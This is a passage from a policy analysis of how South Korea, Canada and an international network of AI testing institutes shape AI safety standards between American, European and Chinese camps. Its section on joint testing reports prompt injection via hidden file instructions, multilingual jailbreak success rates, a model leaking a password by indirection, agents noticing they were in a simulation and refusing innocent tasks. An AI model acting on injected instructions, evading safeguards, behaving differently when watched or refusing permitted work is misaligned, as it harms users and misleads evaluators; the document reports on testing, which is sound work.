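On 11 June 2026 KATS signed a memorandum of understanding in Singapore with the standards bodies of Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. The five bodies agreed to cooperate on "pre-standardization", the work of defining concepts and test methods before a formal project begins. They plan workshops, technical reports and pilot projects in areas such as manufacturing and health care. They aim to send the joint drafts to SC 42, according to *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026).

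KATS presented the pact as a response to the rivalry between the United States and China. KATS head Kim Dae-ja said the five countries had built a framework for expressing diverse views as competition between the two powers grew (Hong, 2026, *South Korea Partners with 4 Nations, Including UK and Australia*). Kim also wanted to help Korean companies expand abroad by linking the work to a government programme for AI in factories.

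The five members could supply all the experts that a new SC 42 project needs on their own. But if all 49 P-members voted, the five would need 28 more votes to reach two-thirds.

The pact could help its members broker an agreement later, because a tested draft with five sponsors is harder to ignore than a proposal from one country. The pact now includes none of the three camps. Four of the five countries are military allies of the United States, so Chinese experts may not see the group as neutral. The announcements do not mention a Chinese partner or a plan to consult one.

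### American, Chinese and Japanese partners

South Korea has a separate channel to the American standards system. According to Kwon's *Launch of the Korea-US Standard Cooperation Dialogue*, KATS and ANSI began a regular dialogue in December 2021, with AI among the subjects. ANSI's draft agenda for their next forum, *2026 U.S.–Korea Standards Forum* (2026), listed the heads of both bodies as speakers in Denver on 31 July 2026. The AI panel was to include people from HP, a Korean university and a Korean testing laboratory. The agenda included a discussion of shared technical problems but no plans for a joint text.

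South Korea also has a channel to China and Japan. The three countries' standards associations started the Northeast Asia Standards Cooperation Forum in 2002, where they look for subjects to propose jointly to ISO and IEC. In principle this suits a Korean broker, because a joint proposal on AI testing would already have three of the five countries it needs, including China and an American ally. But South Korea does not appear to have used the forum for AI safety. ETRI does not mention Chinese or Japanese partners in its account of Parts 2 and 7, and KATS chose neither country for its pact in June.

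### Safety duties in the AI Basic Act

South Korea has its own law on AI, the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. It puts different duties on different types of system:

| Type of system | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output |
| "High-impact" AI, which can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy and hiring | Manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
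| Very large models, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations for training | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry |

The Act resembles both European and American rules. Its "high-impact" category is close to the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act, and ETRI mentions the two together. Its computing threshold is the same as the one in California's Senate Bill 53 and President Biden's 2023 executive order, while the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk at one-tenth of that amount. South Korea may have reached some of these choices independently, but its lawmakers were well aware of the European law, which the EU had adopted a few months before they passed theirs.

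The Korean Act is milder than the European one. It bans no uses of AI, and its largest fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), a negligible amount for a large developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. An American company might therefore object less to the Korean Act, although both regulate similar subjects.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that the Act makes South Korea a more credible regulator in international forums. This is plausible, since Korean delegates can speak from experience about what companies find difficult. But combining European and American ideas in a domestic law does not bring the two sides together, because neither has to change anything. South Korea would do more as a broker if its regulator accepted a test report based on Part 2 and persuaded the Europeans to accept the same report.

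### Chips and the reasons to wait

South Korea is the world's second-largest producer of semiconductors, and Tran cites a projection that it would make more than 60 per cent of all memory chips in 2025. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. Samsung and SK Hynix, its two largest producers, have factories in China that use American equipment.

The American government restricted the supply of such equipment to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. It gave the two Korean companies waivers so they could supply their Chinese factories without applying for a licence each time. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers, and at the end of the year it replaced them with annual approvals. The United States can therefore reconsider every year whether South Korea's most important companies may keep their Chinese factories up to date.

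President Lee Jae Myung has tied his AI policy closely to American companies. In *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July speech to business leaders, he promised to make South Korea an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain. He spoke briefly about the AI Basic Act and did not mention China or technical standards. His government has a technology agreement with the United States and belongs to Pax Silica. In June, its AI Safety Institute agreed to exchange test methods and benchmarks with OpenAI, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety in high-risk sectors* (2026). The agreement may improve Korean testing, but a Chinese developer might expect similar treatment.

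This position could make Korean officials cautious in SC 42. Suppose Chinese experts want the red-teaming guidance to recommend giving test records to government inspectors, and American experts want companies to keep them confidential. If a Korean editor proposes a compromise that favours China, American officials may remember it when the equipment approvals come up for renewal. If the compromise favours the United States, China can make business harder for the Korean factories. It would be safer to ask for another round of comments or leave the question to national law, though the disagreement would remain. Tran calls this general approach hedging, since it keeps both relationships open and postpones damaging choices.

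There is no direct evidence that the chip trade has affected a Korean vote or draft. At SC 42's plenary in October 2024, South Korea did not join the American and British objection to a ballot on a proposal with a Chinese editor. That is consistent with hedging, but most other members did not object either. Jeon's five years of work on Part 2 also suggest that South Korea does not want to delay everything. It seems willing to lead on methods that all sides find useful, and is more likely to be cautious where they disagree about what companies must disclose or which harms count. Part 7 has a target date of December 2027, so Jeon will probably have to deal with any such disagreement in the coming year.

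## Canada: standards work between American, European and Chinese partners

Canadian experts proposed the project that became ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on how an organization should manage AI. Canada has also signed AI agreements with the EU, several European countries, Australia and South Korea, and in 2026 it began rebuilding relations with China. It has contacts in the American, European and Chinese camps but has dealt with each separately. No Canadian proposal on safety is known to have led any two of them to accept the same text or test.

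### The Standards Council's programme

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) is a state-owned corporation that represents Canada in ISO and IEC. It approves national standards, which other organizations usually write, and accredits the firms that check whether companies follow them.

The Standards Council of Canada's (SCC) work on AI grew out of a data project. In 2019, SCC started a collaborative that consulted 220 people from government, industry, universities, civil society and Indigenous organizations. A roadmap followed in 2021, and the next year SCC set up its AI and data governance programme to act on the roadmap's recommendations, according to SCC's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Standardization Strategies and Tools*. In 2025, SCC was still asking outsiders to write strategies for some of those recommendations, according to its *Call for Proposals* (2025).

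Canada has written some AI standards of its own and adopted others. The CIO Strategy Council, an association of chief information officers, published a national standard on the ethical design and use of automated decision systems and then one on data governance (Research Money, *New national standard for data governance published*). CSA, a Canadian standards organization, adopted the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a Canadian standard (CSA, 2025).

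A "mirror committee" of Canadian experts follows SC 42's work and prepares comments on its drafts. Its chair in 2024 was Olivier Blais, the founder of Moov AI. His *ISO/IEC 42001 AI management system*, from July of that year, gives small and medium-sized firms a practical guide to the new standard (Blais, 2024).

### What Canada did for ISO/IEC 42001

The main evidence of Canada's role is the Standards Council of Canada (SCC)'s *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). It credits Canadian experts in SC 42 with proposing the standard in 2020 and says hundreds of experts then worked on it for four years. SCC does not name the Canadians, the editor of the text or any clause that came from Canada. It also gives the wrong year for the standard's publication, 2024, while the CSA edition dates the original to December 2023.

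*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) explains that the standard requires an organization to have policies, assign roles and control risks, but does not assess individual tools. A certified insurer, for example, should have someone in charge of the model that flags suspicious claims, but a customer cannot tell from the certificate how many honest claims the model flags.

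Before publication, SCC tried out a draft on ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta. The accounting firm EY played the auditor. They went through these steps:

1. ATB completed the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a federal tool that scores an algorithm on its intended use, its risks and the measures taken against them.
2. EY turned the draft standard into specific controls and compared ATB's practices with them.
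3. ATB improved its practices and completed the assessment against the draft.
4. ATB used the federal tool again, to see whether its score had changed.

ATB's score for reducing risk went up. The Standards Council of Canada calls this a potential link between certification and better handling of AI risks. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the trial included only one company and had no comparison group. EY also helped ATB improve, which an auditor would not normally do, and ATB may have scored better the second time partly because it already knew the tool.

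EY and ATB had the most trouble establishing whether ATB's list of its AI models was complete. A large company may have AI inside software it bought for another purpose, or in a department that nobody thinks of as technical, and it cannot control the risks of a model it has overlooked. The same difficulty would arise with any safety standard that applies to a whole organization.

Participants were also unsure what words such as "bias" and "organization" covered. The mirror committee passed this feedback on to the international committee, but according to SCC it "could not be incorporated" into the standard. SCC gives no reason, though the text may have been too far advanced to change.

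Later in its work on SC 42, the Canadian National Body (2024) proposed a process for coordinating terms across the committee's projects, citing ISO/IEC 42001 as one reason. This is useful because, if "bias" means different things in a management standard and a testing standard, a company can satisfy one and fail the other with the same system. But consistent vocabulary does not settle which harms the camps want companies to test for.

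Canada may have a better chance to act as a broker in accreditation. SCC accredits the firms that certify companies, and in September 2025 it announced the first firm it had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, MHM Advisory. Accreditation bodies also meet internationally to make their work comparable. In 2024 an SCC manager led a working group on AI in the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation, which has both Chinese and American members. That group could, for instance, agree on how an auditor should check a company's list of AI models. If Chinese and American accreditors both used the method, Canada could credibly claim to have acted as a broker, but SCC does not report any such result.

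### Standards after the AI and Data Act

SCC had expected the standard to support the "forthcoming" Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, writing in 2024 that management standards could help to meet regulatory objectives such as those in the act. The bill lapsed in January 2025, and the government has not reintroduced it. According to Mondaq's *Canada’s 2026 AI Strategy*, the government relies instead on privacy reform, new online safety legislation, safety institutions and funding. Existing laws on privacy, human rights and consumer protection still apply to AI.

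In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched "AI for All", a national strategy that includes promises to renew funding for SCC's AI programme and "shape global AI standards", according to Law360 Canada's *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming as part of Ottawa’s new national*. The government also plans a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" programme to help buyers find trustworthy products. Foreign companies could reuse certificates they already hold if the government bases the programme on international standards, but they would face additional paperwork if it uses purely Canadian criteria.

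The bill's failure also left standards with less legal force. Under an AI law, a regulator might have accepted certification as evidence that a company had met its duties. Companies now seek certification mostly because customers ask for it or it helps with sales. Canada also has less to offer in negotiations with the EU, since it has no general AI law that European companies must satisfy.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) contributes research and model testing. The strategy gives it another 50 million Canadian dollars to track new risks, do technical research and carry out transparent evaluations, according to *Canadas AI for All Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones. CAISI also takes part in the Network's joint tests. It has no vote in SC 42, so SCC or another member would have to propose any method CAISI develops.

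CAISI's clearest commitment on standards is a July 2026 agreement with its South Korean counterpart. The two institutes will support "internationally recognized and interoperable guidelines and standards" for evaluating frontier AI, exchange test methods and discuss the risks of AI-generated content, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI* (2026). The announcement does not name a standard they intend to write. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), signed in March, covers cooperation between the two countries' safety institutes. South Korea and Australia are American allies, so neither agreement gives CAISI a new channel for working with China.

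### Agreements with Europe

Canada's most detailed commitments are with the EU. Ministers from both sides met in Montréal on 8 December 2025, and three parts of Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) bear directly on safety standards:

- SCC will continue to exchange information on AI standards with CEN and CENELEC.
- CAISI and the EU's AI Office will work together more closely on AI safety, with more detailed cooperation possible later.
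- The two sides will begin "exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of conformity assessments for products that use AI.

The talks on mutual recognition could matter most to companies. For example, a Canadian manufacturer might make a lift in which an AI system controls when the doors may close. If the EU recognized Canadian assessments, a Canadian firm could test the lift and the manufacturer would not need to pay for a second test in Europe. But the talks are to follow the procedure in the EU's AI Act, so the Canadian tester would presumably be applying European requirements. An agreement would make it cheaper to comply with EU rules but would place no obligations on the United States or China.

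Canada's agreements with individual European countries have less to do with standards. A digital alliance with Germany, announced in December 2025, lists AI safety and policy interoperability among possible subjects, according to the AI Governance Tracker, an online record of Canadian policy. The two countries' further declaration, signed in February 2026, concentrates on computing infrastructure, research and talent (Global News, *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S*). In May, Canada signed a memorandum with Spain. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon, His Majesty King Felipe VI of Spain and Spanish Deputy* (2026) presents it as a way to support innovation, investment and jobs.

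### The American market and the reopening towards China

Canada signed its December agreements with the EU, Germany and the United Kingdom around the time of a meeting of G7 ministers. The United States sent representatives but announced no similar agreement with Canada, according to CFJC Today's *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers’ meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals* (2025). Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the country had a robust trade relationship with the United States but was deepening its ties with Europe.

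The United States has influence even without a new agreement, because a Canadian software company with mostly American customers has to meet their requirements. Those customers may know NIST's framework better than any European standard. Carney wants to reduce Canada's economic reliance on the United States, but doing so will take much longer than signing memoranda.

Canada's prime minister visited Beijing from 14 to 17 January 2026. The *Joint Statement of the China-Canada Leaders' Meeting* (Governments of China and Canada, 2026) covers trade, energy, finance, policing and culture. Neither the statement nor the trade roadmap published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) has a clause on AI or AI standards. The closest item in the roadmap is a promise to discuss more dialogue on e-commerce. The two governments were willing to discuss technical rules in other areas, since they signed arrangements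 on wooden buildings and the health requirements for pet food.

Relations improved further in November, when Canada and China agreed to more market access for financial services and more contact between their regulators, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada and China sign deal to deepen financial sector ties* (2026). The regulators could use this contact to compare how banks test AI models, but the announcement does not mention this.

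Canada made these agreements after President Trump had suggested a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if the country entered a major trade deal with China. The financial agreement is probably too small to count as such a deal, so it is only modest evidence of Canada's independence. Washington has not publicly threatened Canada over an AI standard.

Chinese experts have their own reasons to doubt Canada's neutrality. According to ARY News' *Canada, China set for 'historic' gains from new partnership, Carney says*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University called Canada a core American ally and said it was "very unlikely to realign strategically away from Washington". SC 42 delegates who share his view may treat a Canadian draft as coming from the American side even if Washington was not involved.

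### Carney's call to middle powers

Later in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Carney called on middle powers to act together instead of each negotiating alone with a great power. The speech is not known to have led to any proposal for an AI standard.

Two later initiatives fit the idea. In June, SCC joined the five-country pact to prepare joint drafts for SC 42, though South Korea's standards agency did not credit Carney when explaining the pact.

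The other initiative is a non-binding declaration on AI safety that Canada joined in November. Its signatories plan a common risk management framework and a public collection of risk assessments in a standardized format, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. This would make the assessments easier to compare than the Hiroshima reports. The first supporters include Japan, Norway and the Netherlands, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Global News does not list the American or Chinese government. France led the work, so the idea does not appear to be Canada's. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but said it would fail unless regulators followed it up.

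Canada has taken part in AI standardization, but the public record does not show it brokering agreement on safety content between American, European and Chinese partners. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to an example, because American, European and Chinese companies can all seek certification under it. Canada's documented contribution was to propose the project, and there is no evidence that Canadians settled a dispute among the partners over the text.

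The main reason is that Canada's agreements with Europe and other allies mention AI safety, but its agreements with China leave AI out. SCC's programme has also concentrated on helping Canadian organizations use standards and certify against them, which can succeed without any agreement between the United States and China. The government now has a financial interest as well, since Carney has announced a 1.6-billion-dollar investment in the Canadian developer Cohere. If Canada proposed tests for general-purpose models, other countries could reasonably ask whether it had designed them to suit Cohere.

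## Joint model testing by the network of AI safety institutes

Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom test AI models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). This group of government bodies also includes the United States and the European Union but not China, so it can connect at most two of the three camps. However, its members have run the same tests on the same models and compared the results, which few other international bodies have tried.

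### How the Network began

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the Network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the American think tank CSIS. The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership was the same in July 2026. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement that led to the Network but take part only through the EU.

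The United States was the network's first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three subjects for the first phase: AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that others build on) and risk assessment for advanced systems. The group was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in its founding mission statement (2024) the members described their institutes as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety.

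Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it was closer to a gathering of separate bodies than to an organization.

### Why China is not a member

China had taken part in the summits that led to the Network. It signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023 and sent representatives to Seoul, where the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined a set of voluntary safety commitments. But China did not sign the Seoul statement on cooperation between institutes and was not listed as a member in San Francisco. Some individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings there, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from DigiChina, a Stanford University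 project on Chinese technology policy.

DigiChina calls the reasons for China's absence "unclear" and reports three guesses. China may have been slow to set up its own institute, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then receiving no invitation.

Some prominent Chinese figures did want China to join. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that in July 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could take part. Two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), an opinion piece in the state-owned China Daily, argued against excluding Beijing from setting global norms.

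A Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. It is a consortium of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and according to its website, it represents China in dialogue with similar bodies abroad. It planned its launch event for 11 February in Paris, during the AI summit. The lack of a Chinese institute can therefore explain China's absence in 2024, but not its absence since then. The members' reluctance is a likelier explanation, though Beijing may never have asked to join.

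### Three rounds of testing

The Network's members have published results from three joint exercises.

| | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October to November 2024 | Up to February 2025 | Planned for April to July 2025 |
| Lead countries | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cyber) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cyber) |
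| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each strand |
| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 in the strand on leaks and fraud |
| Tasks | Maths, reading and multilingual questions | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm, plus cyber tasks | 156 agent tasks per language, plus 119 cyber tasks |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | A judge model, then people | Two judge models and people; success rate on cyber tasks |

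The pilot was a practice run using public tests that the members already thought were too easy. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, on a set of school maths problems, the American team got 96.4 per cent, the British team 94.8 and the Singaporean team 89.9, although all three had tested the same model. The teams shared their code and found that the scores differed because they had set different limits on how much text the model could produce while working out an answer, and because their software picked out the final answer in different ways. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

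On a reading test, the scores differed because of deliberate choices by the teams. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in the British one. If a standard had required a score of 80 without specifying the instructions, the model would have passed only the American test.

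*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger part of the second exercise. The institutes took English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) and translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A third model, the judge, rated each answer from the two models being tested as acceptable or unacceptable. Human annotators then rated the same answers, and their rating overrode the judge's when the two disagreed.

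On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the areas tested. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

In the British-led cyber strand, the UK institute tested Mistral Large on two sets of hacking problems, one public and one from France. Japan and South Korea translated problems to see whether the language affected the model's skill.

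### Whether the United States took part

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' account of the second exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), lists nine participants, not including the United States. Vij and colleagues list the same nine. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which covers both strands, names the United States among the members that provided "input and analysis" on the cyber tests. The United States therefore contributed to the second exercise, but apparently not to its multilingual strand.

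The same nine participants took part in the third exercise, again without the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, wrote the version of the public test set Cybench used in the cyber strand. American involvement thus shrank from leading the pilot to commenting on the second exercise and supplying code for the third. The start of this decline is hard to attribute to the Trump administration alone, because preparations for the second exercise probably began before it took office in January 2025.

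### Testing agents

An AI agent uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes three kinds of task used in the third exercise. In the first, the user asked the agent outright to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. In the second, the request was innocent, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction while working, such as one in a file to send the user's money to a stranger. In the third, the request was innocent but risky. For example, the user asked the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user first.

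The tools were simulated, so nobody lost money. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, said the exercise was planned for April to July.

The stronger agent passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14 and 35 per cent. These figures are much lower than those for chat in the second exercise, but they do not measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail a task by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. A few agents also identified the setting as a simulation. One of them produced a false identity while warning that such exercises needed responsible use, and it might have behaved differently with a real form.

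In the cyber strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 "capture the flag" problems, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of problem set mattered most. Removing a programming tool or rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference. One model reached its text limit on 81 per cent of the harder problems it failed, but doubling the limit hardly helped, so the limit probably did not cause these failures.

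The teams let each model try every problem ten times. One model solved 45 of the 79 problems in the easier set on some attempts but not on others. With a single attempt, its result on more than half the set would have depended partly on luck. The same uncertainty affects the Network's multilingual tests and its tests on leaks and fraud, which used a single run for each model and language.

### How a judge model raised a Japanese safety score

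Judge models save time, since a person needs hours to read what a model can grade in minutes. Their errors can also change a safety score considerably. Japan's institute compared the two methods on 400 answers that each model gave to Japanese prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property:

| | Unacceptable, according to the judge | Unacceptable, according to people | Safety score from the judge | Safety score from people |
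|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 41 | 81 | 89.8% | 79.8% |
| Model 2 | 11 | 30 | 97.3% | 92.5% |

The score is the share of acceptable answers. For Model 1, the judge accepted 40 of the 81 answers that people rejected, which raised the score by 10 points. People also rejected every answer that the judge rejected, so its errors only raised the score. Subtracting a fixed amount from each model's score would not correct this, because the judge overrated Model 2 by about 5 points. The errors also narrowed the gap between the two models from nearly 13 points to 7.5.

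The judge was most often wrong when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. It could also miss simpler failures. In a French test, the tester told a model to keep the password "Delta012" secret and then asked for it. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge scored this as keeping the secret.

The human ratings also have problems. In the second exercise, annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. Many languages had few annotators, and one Korean reviewer rated the same answer differently on a second reading.

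Translation can also change a score. In the jailbreaking tests, which had 251 prompts, attacks on Model 1 succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. A company that tested this model only in English would have missed how much more vulnerable it was in Japanese.

Part of such a gap may come from the test itself. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt meant to get a model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" was harmless under Canadian law because the copyright expired there in 2016. In French, a model scored as safe on one prompt because it failed to decode the hidden question. A model that understands a language poorly can therefore look safer than it is, and may become more dangerous as it improves.

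### The loss of the word "safety"

The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025. They confirmed the Network's change of name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI.

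MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" in its headline but reported the change neutrally. A more critical reading is that the members dropped a word that had become unwelcome in Washington. The British and American institutes had both already removed it from their names that year. American officials also describe the Network in terms of national interest. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

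The new name describes the Network's work fairly well. Even under the old name, the pilot tested school maths and reading, and its organizers said they were studying methods, not looking for new safety results. The second and third exercises dealt directly with harm, but their reports also treat the scores as secondary. The next exercises will be better evidence of the Network's purpose than its name is. If the Network stops testing for fraud, leaks and jailbreaking, its purpose will have changed.

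As coordinator, the United Kingdom helps shape the programme and led the work on written guidance in 2026. The announcement gave it no power to bind other members.

### What the members agreed in San Diego

In February 2026 the British institute published the results of the San Diego talks in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should:

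- decide what a test is for before they design or run it;
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the test;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately in their reports;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and make tests realistic;
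- consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these eight points match problems found in the joint exercises. The reading test in the pilot showed why settings must suit the purpose, and the multilingual tests showed why testing in English alone is not enough. None of the points covers which harms to test for or what score is good enough.

The members and industry representatives did not settle whether a test should start from a "risk model", an explanation of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators with little money and time should do first, which results evaluators should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model.

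UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members had published their own answers by the Seoul meeting in July 2026. Singapore wrote about whole systems. Canada wrote about sharing information and recommended openness except where details could help people misuse a model, as with data on weapons or cyberattacks. France advised evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests before running deeper ones. None of the three papers is about risk models, the question closest to the dispute over safety content, because a tester who starts from a risk model has to say which harm matters.

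### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for the Seoul meeting. The document is for outside testers who use existing tests and grade the results with software or a judge model. It covers the process from choosing a purpose to checking the finished run for errors.

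A tester might want to test a model with 400 questions about medicines. The tester can use a few questions to explore how the model behaves, and most of the rest to improve the instructions. The Network suggests keeping 20 to 30 per cent, here 80 to 120 questions, for the final score, and not looking at them before then. Otherwise the tester may adjust the instructions to suit those questions and get a score that the model would not repeat on new ones. The percentages are a starting point, since someone with thousands of questions can divide them differently.

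The guidance also tells testers to compare a judge model's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. This comparison would probably have exposed the Japanese problem early. In a random sample of 100 answers from Model 1, people would on average have rejected about 20 and the judge about 10.

Other parts recommend that testers turn off internet access unless the task needs it, because a model may cheat by looking up the answers online. They also recommend reporting any sign that the model detected it was being tested.

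The document's scope is narrow, leaving out red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether AI helps people do harm. A developer could follow all its advice and still not know whether an attacker can get past the model's safeguards. The document also leaves most detail on agents to other publications, although the members plan to work on agents next.

### The way into formal standards

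The Network is not a standards body, as Adan and colleagues noted, so someone else has to propose its methods to one. Singapore took a first step when it cited joint tests by several countries' institutes in its proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8. MLCommons, which is helping with that project, also supplied 400 of the prompts for the multilingual exercise.

The drafters still have time to use the July guidance. A requirement to check judge models' judgments against people's, or to keep the final questions separate, would be a recognizable sign of the Network's influence. But the requirement might originate with NIST, whose draft guide on automated tests, NIST AI 800-2, is the source the Network relies on most.

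The multilingual results have also reached companies informally. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, cites them as evidence that safeguards against jailbreaking can be weaker in other languages.

### What passed between the Americans and the Europeans

The third exercise provides the best evidence of a connection between two camps. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, used American code to run cyber tests and compared its results with the British and Australian teams' results. The code is public, so the Europeans could have used it without the Network. But the institutes also had to agree on the number of attempts, the length limits and other settings, and the United Kingdom led that work.

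The July guidance is based mainly on the NIST draft, and a footnote connects it to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code requires developers to show that their evaluations measure what they claim to, and that the results are repeatable and hold outside the test. An American company whose outside tester followed the Network's guidance would have useful records on all three points. However, the guidance does not oblige the AI Office to accept those records, or an American agency to accept European ones.

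The middle powers deserve some credit for keeping the two sides in one programme. As the Americans stepped back, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the second and third exercises, with Japan co-leading the second. The United States was still involved enough to host the San Diego meeting. The text they produced is also more specific about methods than the Hiroshima code.

It is harder to say whether they changed the American position. NIST says the San Diego consensus reflects many of the American centre's own efforts. If so, the Network may mostly be spreading American testing practice to countries that already wanted it. The point about languages and cultures is the most likely contribution from Singapore and Japan, since their exercise produced the evidence for it, but the Network does not say who proposed each point. The subject was also easy to agree on. No member had to give up its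 own list of harms, and nobody is known to have faced pressure to leave out a method.

### Does leaving China out keep the Network workable?

Adan and colleagues give practical reasons for keeping the membership small. Institutes may want to share methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities or findings about cyberattacks, and a rival could use either to build stronger systems or weapons. Companies may refuse to let an institute test their models if the results will be shared widely. Members also need good computer security, and some already have agreements to share intelligence with each other.

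These reasons are strong for secret work, but the joint exercises involved little of it. The pilot and the second exercise used open models that anyone could download, and mostly public questions. The third included one closed model but also drew mainly on public tests. The Network has published its guidance as well. A Chinese institute could have taken part in most of this without learning any secrets.

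The political case for excluding China is stronger. The American centre takes part partly to counter "authoritarian influence", so it might leave if China joined, and the Network would then connect only the Europeans and the middle powers. But exclusion also leaves Chinese developers and regulators with no part in the methods their competitors are agreeing on, and so with less reason to use them.

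Adan and colleagues suggested a compromise in which Chinese universities or individual experts would join particular projects as non-voting observers. The multilingual work would suit this well. Australia ran a separate check of the Mandarin tests, and Canada's institute wrote the Cantonese analysis with the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. Researchers in China could help write Mandarin prompts that fit how people there use AI, and grade an open model's answers alongside the Australians. The members would risk very little information and would learn whether the US government objects only to sharing secrets with China or to working with it at all.

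## Scientific agreements that include American and Chinese experts

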